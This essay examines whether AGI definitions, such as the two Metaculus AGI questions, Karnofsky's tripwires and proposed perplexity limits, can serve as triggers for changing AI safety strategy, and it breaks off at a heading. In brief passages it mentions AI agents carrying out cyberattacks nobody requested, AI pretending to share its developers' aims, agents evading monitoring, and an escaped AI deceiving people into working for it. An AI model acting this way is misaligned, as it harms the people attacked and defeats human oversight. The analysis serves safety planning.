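# AGI definitions from forecasters and AI labs as triggers for changing AI safety strategy

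## What a milestone must do to serve as a trigger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, unlike narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does one kind of thing well. Older writers used the terms "strong AI" or "human-level artificial intelligence". According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel then popularised the term AGI. Several AI companies name AGI as their goal, and forecasters try to predict when it will arrive. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from AI through misuse or loss of human control, often plan around its arrival.

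A plan that depends on AGI arriving needs a way to tell that it has arrived, and people disagree about what would count. Even "human-level" is ambiguous, because humans differ enormously in skill, education and access to tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no reference point without an agreed set of tasks and a fixed budget of resources. An AI that matches the median adult on office work and one that matches the best living specialist in every field could arrive years apart, yet both could be called human-level. Legg and Marcus Hutter preferred to speak of "universal intelligence" because they thought human intelligence was too limited a standard.

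More evidence about what AI can do has not settled whether any system counts as AGI. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. That paper compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, terms from politics, art and morality that both describe and praise, so that competent people keep disagreeing about them whatever the facts. Many definitions come from the companies that build the systems, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the strengths of a company's own models influence the definition it offers. The same paper reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models are already a kind of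 AGI, since Anthropic's model Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

Much of the argument over whether AGI has arrived therefore comes from people using different definitions without saying so, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out. This is a nuisance in a debate, but anyone who has promised to change course "when we get AGI" has promised nothing specific until they pick a definition.

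### Why decide in advance

A trigger is a condition that someone sets in advance, along with the change of strategy they will make once it is met. A plan to "rethink everything at AGI" doesn't qualify, because it commits nobody to a specific change.

Imagine a safety organisation with thirty researchers. Some of them work on theory that might pay off in ten years. If the systems that matter will exist in two, that work will come too late, so one possible change is to drop it. Another is to move staff to urgent work at the AI companies, such as checking how new models behave before staff there put them to use. Places for such people now exist: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The organisation could also start calling for a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We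 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes this position for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. (Dario Amodei disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he wants to slow down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.)

All three changes do harm if they come too early. The ten-year theory that was dropped might have been what mattered, and if an organisation calls for a pause on thin evidence, fewer people will listen the second time.

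Some people set no milestone in advance and decide when the moment comes, which sometimes works. Amodei thinks slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, for two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its own successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason is a definition of AGI, and it is hard to see how anyone would have specified the second in advance.

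The argument for deciding early is that pressure distorts judgement. People whose money, status or years of work depend on a conclusion can nearly always find a reason why the latest development is not yet the serious one. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes conditions for a pause that a reasonable person might have written in 2020, including AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that AI has since met or nearly met all of them while development continued. The list's obvious weakness is that it was compiled with hindsight, but this also supports deciding early, because nobody can now show what people would have agreed to in 2020 when they did not write it down.

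### If-then commitments and tripwires

The idea took its present form in rules for AI developers. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer will have specific safeguards ready or else delay the model. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His main example is the ability to coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards in that case protect against users who try to extract such advice and thieves who try to steal the model.

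Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the first company policies appeared late that year. The newsletter Transformer also credits the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government. The forum post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recounts that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with many co-authors, recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025.

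A promise to add safeguards once a capability arrives is appealing partly because people who disagree about timing can both sign it. Someone who expects the capability next year expects safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond some testing. A developer can also estimate when its models will reach the tripwire and hire security staff in time.

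Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) lists criteria for a good tripwire. The capability should be tied to a plausible account of how harm would occur, and the potential damage should be very high. The safeguards should need long preparation, since otherwise people can add them later. The capability should be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test, and it should be one that might emerge fairly soon. For a milestone meant to redirect safety work in general, most of these criteria reduce to being unambiguous, early enough and tied to risk.

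### Unambiguous

A milestone is unambiguous if independent observers with the available evidence agree on whether AI has met it. It helps to ask what the milestone measures, who judges it, whether outsiders can see the evidence, and whether anyone runs the test.

Vague wording in a milestone can go unnoticed until models pass the easy tests, when it starts to cause trouble. The company policies of 2023 and 2024 used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Karnofsky observes that this did little harm while models failed even easy tests, because a model that cannot answer questions about weapons falls short however the phrase is interpreted. He proposes describing, next to each tripwire, the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the AI guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon.

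A numerical trigger still leaves room for dispute, though it seems safer than a verbal one. In the newest proposal of this kind, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests "common limits" on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated point. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, explains that Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the perplexity per piece, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much nearer the limit than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider such a metric harder to game than a written argument that a model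 is safe, but still gameable.

A company that judges its own milestone has a commercial interest in the verdict, and outsiders rarely have the access to check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what happens inside those labs. Even outside reviewers invited in by a company are limited in what they can share. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

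Finally, a milestone can serve as a trigger only if someone runs the test for it. Good tests are slow and expensive, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that tests of abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to build.

Anthropic's old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, matched capability levels with safeguards and included a commitment to pause. When Anthropic (2026) announced the replacement, it wrote that preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are out by the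 time such studies finish.

Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards anyway, in May 2025. According to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), there was still no compelling evidence nine months later that the danger was real. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that AI would cross early enough for companies to prevent harm and late enough for everyone else to be persuaded. He also considers binding commitments harder to get right than he had assumed, since a rule written for one situation can force people into wasteful work in another.

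How clear a milestone must be depends on the response it is meant to trigger. An organisation that only wants to reassign its own staff can act once it can no longer rule out that the milestone has been reached. One that wants a pause has to convince governments and rival companies, and an unclear milestone is close to useless for that.

### Early enough

A milestone can be perfectly clear and still arrive too late. Response lead time is the time between deciding on a change of strategy and its taking effect. A milestone is early enough if

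*date AI meets the milestone + delay in recognising it + response lead time < date of danger*

where the date of danger is the point at which AI becomes able to cause the harm in question.

In this example with invented dates, an independent institute gives every new AI model the same exam, and everyone accepts the results. A safety organisation decides that when a model passes, it will move twenty researchers into AI companies to build systems for monitoring AI agents. A model passes on 1 March 2030, and the institute announces the result on 1 April, after a month of marking and checking. The organisation acts that day, but it needs nine months to negotiate access, find replacements and get the monitoring working, so the monitoring isn't ready until 1 January 2031. Agents that can evade the companies' existing monitoring appear on 1 October 2030. The response is three months late, even though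 nobody disputed that the milestone had been reached.

Faster marking would not have been enough, because the nine-month response alone would have run past the date. The organisation would have needed a milestone more than three months earlier, or a response that took less than six months. For example, the same examination would have been early enough if the organisation had wanted only to publish a call for a pause. With the text already drafted and the signatories lined up, it could have done so by the middle of April, although getting the pause itself would have had its own lead time. Whether a milestone comes early enough therefore depends on the response it is meant to trigger.

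Moving the first term to the other side makes the condition easier to use. The gap between the milestone and the danger must exceed the recognition delay plus the lead time. In the example, that sum is ten months and the actual gap is seven, so the condition fails. It doesn't matter whether the milestone falls in 2030 or 2045, so people with very different forecasts can still agree on a trigger if they roughly agree on the gap. They may not agree on it, because nobody knows the date of danger. A planner who thinks the gap is equally likely to be 4, 8, 12 or 16 months should give a ten-month response only a 50% chance of arriving in time.

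An AI developer whose safeguards are behind schedule can hold back its own model, which postpones the danger from that model. Other planners, such as safety organisations, have no model to hold back. Developers and safety organisations can both build in what Karnofsky calls a buffer, by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

### Tied to risk

A milestone is tied to risk if meeting it makes a specific danger more likely, and if the danger is unlikely without it. The first condition guards against false alarms. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the event was public and beyond dispute, but it would have been a poor reason to change safety strategy because it made no specific danger more likely. The second condition guards against missed warnings. An AI could coach a novice through making a biological weapon without being able to fold laundry or write a good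 novel, so a milestone that requires those skills may stay unmet after the danger has arrived.

Karnofsky avoids both errors by starting from the harm. He looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after society has reacted. AI-assisted fraud may fall short, he suggests, because banks would respond to the early cases before losses grew too large. Of the six candidates he keeps, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks and one concerns mass persuasion. The sixth is AI that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or that otherwise dramatically speeds up AI progress compared with 2022–2024.

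It is hard for a milestone to pass both this test and the first. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a particular range of perplexity, but adds "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Perplexity also reflects only the first stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Models learn much of their skill at science problems and coding in a later stage, so perplexity could stay the same while the danger grew. The weapons tripwire, by contrast, is very closely linked to harm, but two years of work at Anthropic did not produce a clear verdict on it.

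AGI is not among Karnofsky's six, and the best-known definitions of AGI were written for other purposes. A forecasting site needs questions that somebody can eventually settle, so that it can score the forecasters. Companies publish scales of AI ability to describe progress, and a contract clause divides rights between the parties. None of these purposes required anyone to ask how long a safety team takes to change direction. A definition may still work as a trigger, and it helps if somebody else has already written a clear question and will do the work of settling it.

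## The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has had a question on weakly general AI since January 2020. Users estimate when an event will happen, and the site combines their estimates into a community forecast. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it counts as answered.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which somebody would devise, test and publicly announce such a system. He wanted to narrow a very wide spread of expert opinion. In one survey he cited, half of AI researchers saw even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth put that point at 2100 or later. His text, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, sets four criteria for this weak question. The system must:

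- pass, reliably, the kind of Turing test that a program had to pass for the Loebner contest's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

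One "unified" system has to do all four. Anthony considered them easy for a typical college-educated person, but one of them requires an exam score that three quarters of candidates miss.

Sometime between July and October 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with about 1,800 forecasters and a median forecast of September 2027. AI was solving open research problems in mathematics by then, so school mathematics was not what kept the question open.

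### The Turing test

In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest based on the test in 1990. As Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues recount in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), the best chatbot each year won a bronze medal, but no program ever won the silver medal, worth $25,000, for fooling half the judges.

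After the contest's first round, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber 1993) concluded that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the contest a publicity stunt. The organisers last held it in 2019, before Anthony made its silver medal a criterion.

The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it, whereas exam questions are fixed in advance. The post reconstructs the format of the finals from archived pages. Four judges each questioned four programs over four 25-minute rounds, always with a human alongside for comparison, so each program faced 100 minutes of questioning by experts.

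With only four judges, the result depends a good deal on luck. If a program imitates people so well that the judges can only guess, each judge takes it for the human with probability 1/2. Its chance of fooling at least two of the four, and so winning the silver medal, is 1 − 1/16 − 4/16 = 11/16, or about 69%. A weaker program that each judge catches 60% of the time would still win the medal in about 52% of contests. Anthony presumably wrote "reliably" to rule out lucky wins, but he gave no number of contests or pass rate.

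The closest AI result is in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Their interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its games when instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without that persona. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 passed for the human in 59% of games, according to Temtsin and colleagues.

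Temtsin and colleagues ran their own version with no time limit and got a very different result. Interrogators caught GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. For comparison, the team also staged Turing's original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues call claims that AI has passed the Turing test premature and suggest that their result may extend to other language models. That extension is doubtful because GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and was instructed to answer in formal language in at most two sentences, unlike the way students chat. GPT-5 also held up for 15 minutes, slightly longer than their average game.

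Neither experiment used the kind of judge that Metaculus requires. Metaculus administrators noticed in old transcripts that Loebner judges had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas, and decided that the criterion means an adversarial test by "reasonably well informed judges". Jones and Bergen recruited psychology undergraduates and online workers. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people with a background in computer science, because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

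This could easily change the outcome. In 61% of the games that Jones and Bergen analysed, the interrogator made small talk. The most accurate interrogators were the few who typed nonsense or tried known tricks for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether the tricks worked or whether sharper players happened to use them. An informed judge would start with the tricks. So AI has met the criterion if amateur judges are good enough, but on the administrators' reading no result settles the question, and the Loebner finals are no longer held.

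### The language test and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret. In "The ladder did not fit in the van because it was too long", the word "it" means the ladder, but if "long" is replaced with "short", it means the van. Grammar doesn't settle which noun is meant, so researchers once hoped that a machine would need real knowledge of the world to get such sentences right. Anthony asked for a "robust" version and gave the Winogrande dataset as an example.

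In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, counted this criterion as met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-3 with passing the language test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. Whether GPT-3, a model from 2020, deserves that credit depends on which dataset counts, because Winogrande was built to be harder than the original set of schemas. The choice of dataset makes no practical difference for models of late 2026. The data are public, so anyone can still run the test, but developers gain little from reporting a score.

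The SAT criterion sets a fairly low threshold, a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016, but the text that Our World in Data reproduces also limits the system to fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Anthony evidently wanted to stop a program from passing by memorising old papers, which was a reasonable precaution in 2020 against a program built for the test. Modern language models, however, learn from enormous amounts of internet text, where old exams and their answers are easy to find, and companies rarely publish a full list of their training data. Read literally, the limit would disqualify nearly every leading model, or at least prevent outsiders from confirming that a model qualifies. More recent quotations of the criterion omit the limit, and hardly anyone in the debate treats it as an obstacle.

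AI systems' mathematical ability itself is no longer in doubt. Anyone who wanted a formal result could get one in an afternoon by giving a system photographs of a 2018 SAT math section.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, released in 1984, the player moves through a temple full of traps. The game became a standard problem in AI research because points are rare. A program that learns by trial and error repeats whatever raised its score, and in this game it can play for a very long time without scoring.

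Specialised programs learned to play Montezuma's Revenge well years ago, with human help. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) describes an agent that scored 74,500 points, more than any earlier published result. It practised from chosen moments in a recording of a human player, so it did not have to reach them on its own. Other researchers had their programs save promising positions, selected by handwritten rules, and return to them to explore further. These methods produced programs that played one game very well but could not read an exam question.

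By late 2026 a general model looks like the better candidate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a test where the player has to discover how an unfamiliar environment works. The model also finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Neither test involved Montezuma's Revenge, but it would be surprising if a model that can do both could not get through 24 rooms of an old Atari game.

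A run would still have to satisfy the question's wording, which Anthony wrote with trial-and-error learners in mind. A language model may pause for several seconds before each move. The phrase "equivalent of" 100 hours suggests that only time in the game counts, but the wording is ambiguous. The model has probably also read walkthroughs of the game during training, so a strict judge could object that it did not learn the game "based on just visual inputs". Running the test takes little more than an emulator and time, but no one holds a regular contest for it, as was once done for chatbots.

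### What "unified" excludes

Mollick's list names three different models, but the question requires a single system. Anthony said a unified system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. He wanted to rule out a bundle of separate programs, each built for one task, behind a common front end, and was not asking for introspection.

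People disagree about whether this also rules out special training. One critic imagines a developer fine-tuning (further training) a single model such as GPT-5 on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would then handle every task, with no separate part for Atari, so it would seem to qualify. But it might be no better than before at anything else, and perhaps worse. Defenders of the question answer that a single system with four such different skills would have to be general enough to do many other things too.

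The critic reads the question's wording more accurately. The wording rules out separate subsystems but not training for the four tasks, although Anthony's closing phrase, "a single system applicable to many problems", shows that he hoped for more. The defenders have a practical point, since nobody seems to have tried such training.

The software around a model raises a similar problem. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Most people would call either arrangement one system. It is less clear whether a model that passes control to a separate game-playing program counts as one system, and a developer in a hurry might well build that.

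The clause has influenced at least one bet. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet on "no" and cited two of the requirements as reasons, playing Montezuma's Revenge and being a unified system.

### Who settles the question

According to the text in Our World in Data, the question resolves if somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them. Metaculus does not run the four tests itself. If people dispute a claim that a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote.

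Letting developers vouch for their own system avoids the need to stage a Turing test, but it also gives companies a say in a verdict they may want to advertise. The panel is a sensible check on that, though its members would have to rule on disputed points, such as what "reliably" means or how expert the judges must be. Not everyone trusts experts, either. One participant in the market on weak AGI declined to bet because the outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom they considered biased.

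These rules largely explain why the question stayed open. To resolve it, someone has to present one system with a result on every criterion. Academics test chatbots on conversation and companies test new models on hard mathematics and programming, so the evidence comes in pieces, from different models in different years. A company that wanted to resolve the question would have to recruit informed judges for a contest that no longer exists and have its best model play a video game from 1984. It would gain little from this. The question's open status is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, and a planner who relied on it alone would badly underestimate AI in 2026.

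### The weak question as a trigger

In 2020, a safety organisation's plan to change its strategy when this question resolved would have looked reasonable. The criteria were public, three of the four had numerical thresholds, and there was a procedure for settling disputes.

The question's wording is less clear than it looked. By Mollick's count, AI was one Atari game away from meeting the criteria in February 2026. Under the administrators' reading of the Turing test, it might have been much further away, and anyone who insisted on the original limit on SAT exams could have argued that no leading model was eligible. Better measurement would not settle these disagreements, because they are about the wording. A panel can settle them, but only after someone has made a claim for it to judge.

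The rule for dating the answer makes this worse for a planner, although it is fair to forecasters. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the panel accepts the claim much later. If a company publishes its results on 1 March and the panel votes in favour on 1 September, the question resolves as 1 March, and forecasters who predicted March get full credit. An organisation that was waiting for the verdict has lost six months. Under the timing condition above, those six months are recognition delay, which the official date doesn't show.

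The organisation could instead act on the first credible claim and accept some false alarms. It would still depend on a public announcement, because a system that a company uses only internally, however capable, does not count until the company describes it publicly. The last criterion could also be met only after the danger has arrived. An organisation that waited for all four would probably still have been waiting in 2026, when AI agents carried out the uninvited cyberattacks that helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down.

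A more basic objection is that the criteria have little to do with danger. Playing *Montezuma's Revenge* harms nobody, and neither does working out what a pronoun refers to. The Turing test is a partial exception. Cameron Jones, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes it as "a game about lying for the models", and his co-author Ben Bergen says that plenty of people would like bots that can persuade strangers to reveal their social security numbers. Deception on that scale is a real harm, but it is close to the kind of fraud that Karnofsky left off his list of tripwires.

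Passing the test also depends on skills that a dangerous system may lack, such as pretending not to know things. An AI could be very good at finding security holes and still give itself away by answering every question instantly and correctly. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, said that "no idea" is a more human reply than the exact figure when someone asks for the population of Norway. Bergen thinks that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since the models in his study won by making mistakes as a person would.

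Defenders reply that the four tasks were never meant to be dangerous in themselves. Anthony chose tasks so different from one another that a single system able to do all of them could probably do much else. One defender adds that a system that general could also do AI research, improve itself, and soon be far beyond human control. Anthony's reasoning was convincing in 2020, when most AI systems did one thing. It is weaker now, because language models proved useful for a huge range of work long before anyone had reason to think they could play Montezuma's Revenge. The claim about AI research doesn't follow from the criteria, because neither an SAT score at the 75th percentile nor success at the other three tasks is evidence that a system can do original research.

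In the discussion of the Loebner post, one participant argued that complete automation of AI software research matters more than a silver medal and implies it, since AI that could do all the research would soon produce a system able to win. Another replied that automation might well be harder, because the imaginary person in a Turing test does not have to be a brilliant researcher. Both could be right, in which case a silver medal would be an early sign at best, and research automation would be the development to watch.

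Some critics would therefore drop the four tasks and ask when AI will do AI research as well as the staff of a leading company. The defender who had linked generality to self-improvement objected that by the time anyone could resolve such a question, it might be too late to act on the answer.

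## The Metaculus question on general AI

Metaculus opened *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weak question, as a harder version without the word "weakly". Like the weak question, it sets four criteria for a single unified system, and it has much the same resolution rules. In early December 2026 Metaculus still listed this strong question as open, with about 1,900 forecasters and an estimate of April 2030.

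The prediction market site Manifold runs a copy of the question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* preserves an older version of the criteria in full. The system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read;
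- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and at least 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first answer.

The leading models of late 2026 could almost certainly pass the exam and the programming exercises. The question remains open because of the conversation and car requirements.

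### The exam and the programming exercises

The exam, known as MMLU, covers 57 subjects, from law to virology. Anyone can run it, because the questions are public and a computer can mark the answers. Leading models have averaged above 90% since about 2024.

The 75% minimum in every subject was harder to meet. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last would average 94% and still fail. Part of the difficulty came from mistakes in the exam's answer key, especially in virology, because a system would lose marks for giving the right answers to those questions. Metaculus has since dropped the minimum. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which holds a copy of the page from March 2026, shows only the 90% average.

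APPS is just as easy to run. The software feeds test inputs to each program the AI writes, and under the "strict" scoring that Metaculus chose, a program counts only if it handles every input correctly. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of ideas for forecasters from the time of GPT-4, asked whether progress might stall before AI solved 30% of the interview-level problems. Models have improved enormously since then, and one that codes about as well as Anthropic's top engineers should have little trouble with exercises meant for job candidates. But APPS could have the same problem as the exam. If the tests for more than a tenth of the problems wrongly reject correct programs, no system can reach 90%.

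### Two hours with a suspicious judge

Under the weak question, administrators had to work out from old transcripts how hard the judges should try. The strong question specifies that judges should ask "interesting and difficult questions", chosen to favour the humans, and try to unmask the machine. It still doesn't set a number of judges or a pass rate. It also requires a system that passes "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus considers the test well designed.

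The published experiments each cover only part of this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the longest games, using a Turing test in Finnish with no time limit. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do badly because models see far less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. They described the experiment to the model and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the AI, and 3 were undecided, which is about what guessing would produce.

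The typical judge asked only five questions in this time, although it sounds close to two hours. Every participant was judging one game while answering questions in another. The conversations in the 15-minute games of Jones and Bergen had more messages, with a median of 22 each. A suspicious judge with two hours could ask far more questions.

Many of the Finnish judges also mistook slang and sloppy punctuation for signs of a human, and judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, but they tried this in only 24 of the 178 rounds of questions. Judges who ignored the slang might well have identified the model more often.

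In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) gave the same models an easy and a hard version of the test to see how much the setting matters. In the easy version, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the hard version, the participant chatted with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes, and both humans earned a bonus equal to their basic pay if the participant told the human from the AI. An off-the-shelf model passed the easy version and failed the hard one. The models are old by now, so this is poor evidence about AI in late 2026, but it is better evidence about the test, because the strong question also has the humans working together against the machine. Jones and Bergen offered no such bonus and leave paid judges, expert judges and tests of an hour or more to future work.

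Pictures and sound give the judge more ways to detect a machine, but one-minute video calls are already hard to judge. *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report from 上观新闻, describes a test in which 26 of 54 people took a video model from the company Tavus for a real person, while the previous generation of the system had fooled 2.4%. A judge with two hours could check more than these people could in a minute, for example by asking for a photo of the desk, then half an hour later for another from the opposite side, and comparing them.

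A late-2026 model would probably have a fair chance against amateurs over two hours, but nobody knows how it would do against experts with the same amount of time and a financial reason to win.

### The model car

The robotics criterion is easier to meet than it first appears. It allows any suitable robot body, sets no time limit and requires only one successful build. But the build is long and fiddly, and the robot has to follow the instructions on its own.

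The closest published test is *JARVIS* (2026), in which AI models control robots that build LEGO structures from picture manuals without written instructions. Ready-made movements suited to the task raised the average score across nine models. Scores still fell sharply as the builds got longer, and mistakes were hard to correct.

Robots do better when researchers train them for a specific task. In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed system to assemble full-size furniture in up to seven stages. It succeeded 80% of the time in simulation, compared with 48% for earlier methods, and performed reasonably well on a real robot. But it had practised those stages, while the Metaculus question requires a robot that can work from instructions.

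A rough calculation shows why the length of the task matters. A robot that completes seven stages in a row 80% of the time gets each stage right about 97% of the time, if the stages are equally hard and it never repairs a mistake. At that rate, it would complete a hundred stages in a row about 4% of the time. Better error correction would help more than slightly steadier hands. But one success is enough, so a company willing to buy a couple of dozen kits might succeed by luck.

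Companies are working on more general robots. The startup Generalist says in *The Robots Build Now, Too* that its model can watch a person build a small LEGO structure and then copy it, without task-specific engineering. The robot can see the finished object, which is easier than working from a manual. The Robot Report describes the company's GEN-1 model, trained on half a million hours of real-world data, as starting to master simple tasks. These tasks are still far from assembling a scale model of a racing car, though the gap could close quickly.

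The requirement for one unified system adds difficulty. The system must be able to report its progress aloud and name the parts as it builds, but the models best at conversation are mostly not the ones best at moving robot arms. In JARVIS, a general model writes a program that calls ready-made robot movements, which may or may not count as one system.

### Which dangers need hands

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. An AI could do remote jobs or help with scientific research well before it can build the model car the question requires.

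Most of the dangers that safety planners worry about don't require a machine with skilful hands either. None of Karnofsky's six tripwires obviously depends on one. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments in data centres, and even with biological weapons, a human novice could do the physical work.

Some dangers do depend on capable robots. An AI that had escaped human control would need people to keep power stations running and replace broken hardware until robots could take over. A ruler who wants to govern by force needs the cooperation of soldiers and police unless machines can replace them. Capable robots would remove the protection that this dependence on people provides. That protection is already partial, since an AI could pay or deceive people into doing the work. Assembling a model car is also a better test of whether robots could repair machinery than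 of whether they could replace soldiers.

The model-car criterion is useful to someone who studies what happens once AI no longer needs human labour. They could track it separately and ignore the rest of the question. If an organisation wants to move researchers into AI companies to monitor software agents, waiting for this criterion to be met would only delay the move.

### The opposite complaint

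Other people think the question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will find it absurd to call the system that meets the question's criteria AGI. The creator worries that "a rigid model", one that cannot give itself truly new abilities, might meet all four criteria. In the creator's view, a system would deserve the name if it needed only more scale and resources to run a company or develop new medicines. The market gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but only a handful of people had traded, so the number means little.

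The worry is reasonable, because nothing in the criteria requires the sort of learning that takes a person from slow in a new job to much better after six months. The exam tests knowledge, the programming exercises are short, and a two-hour conversation ends before lasting memory matters much. Building an unfamiliar kit does require some adaptation, and a clever judge could test whether the system can learn an invented card game. But a system could do both without remembering anything the next day.

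80,000 Hours, which also objects to the robotics requirement, similarly complains that the definition includes nothing about working independently over long periods or having new scientific insights, so an AI could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The question can be called both too strict and too lax, because it requires a physical skill that many dangerous systems would not need and omits abilities that would make a system dangerous.

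### Barnett's stricter Turing test

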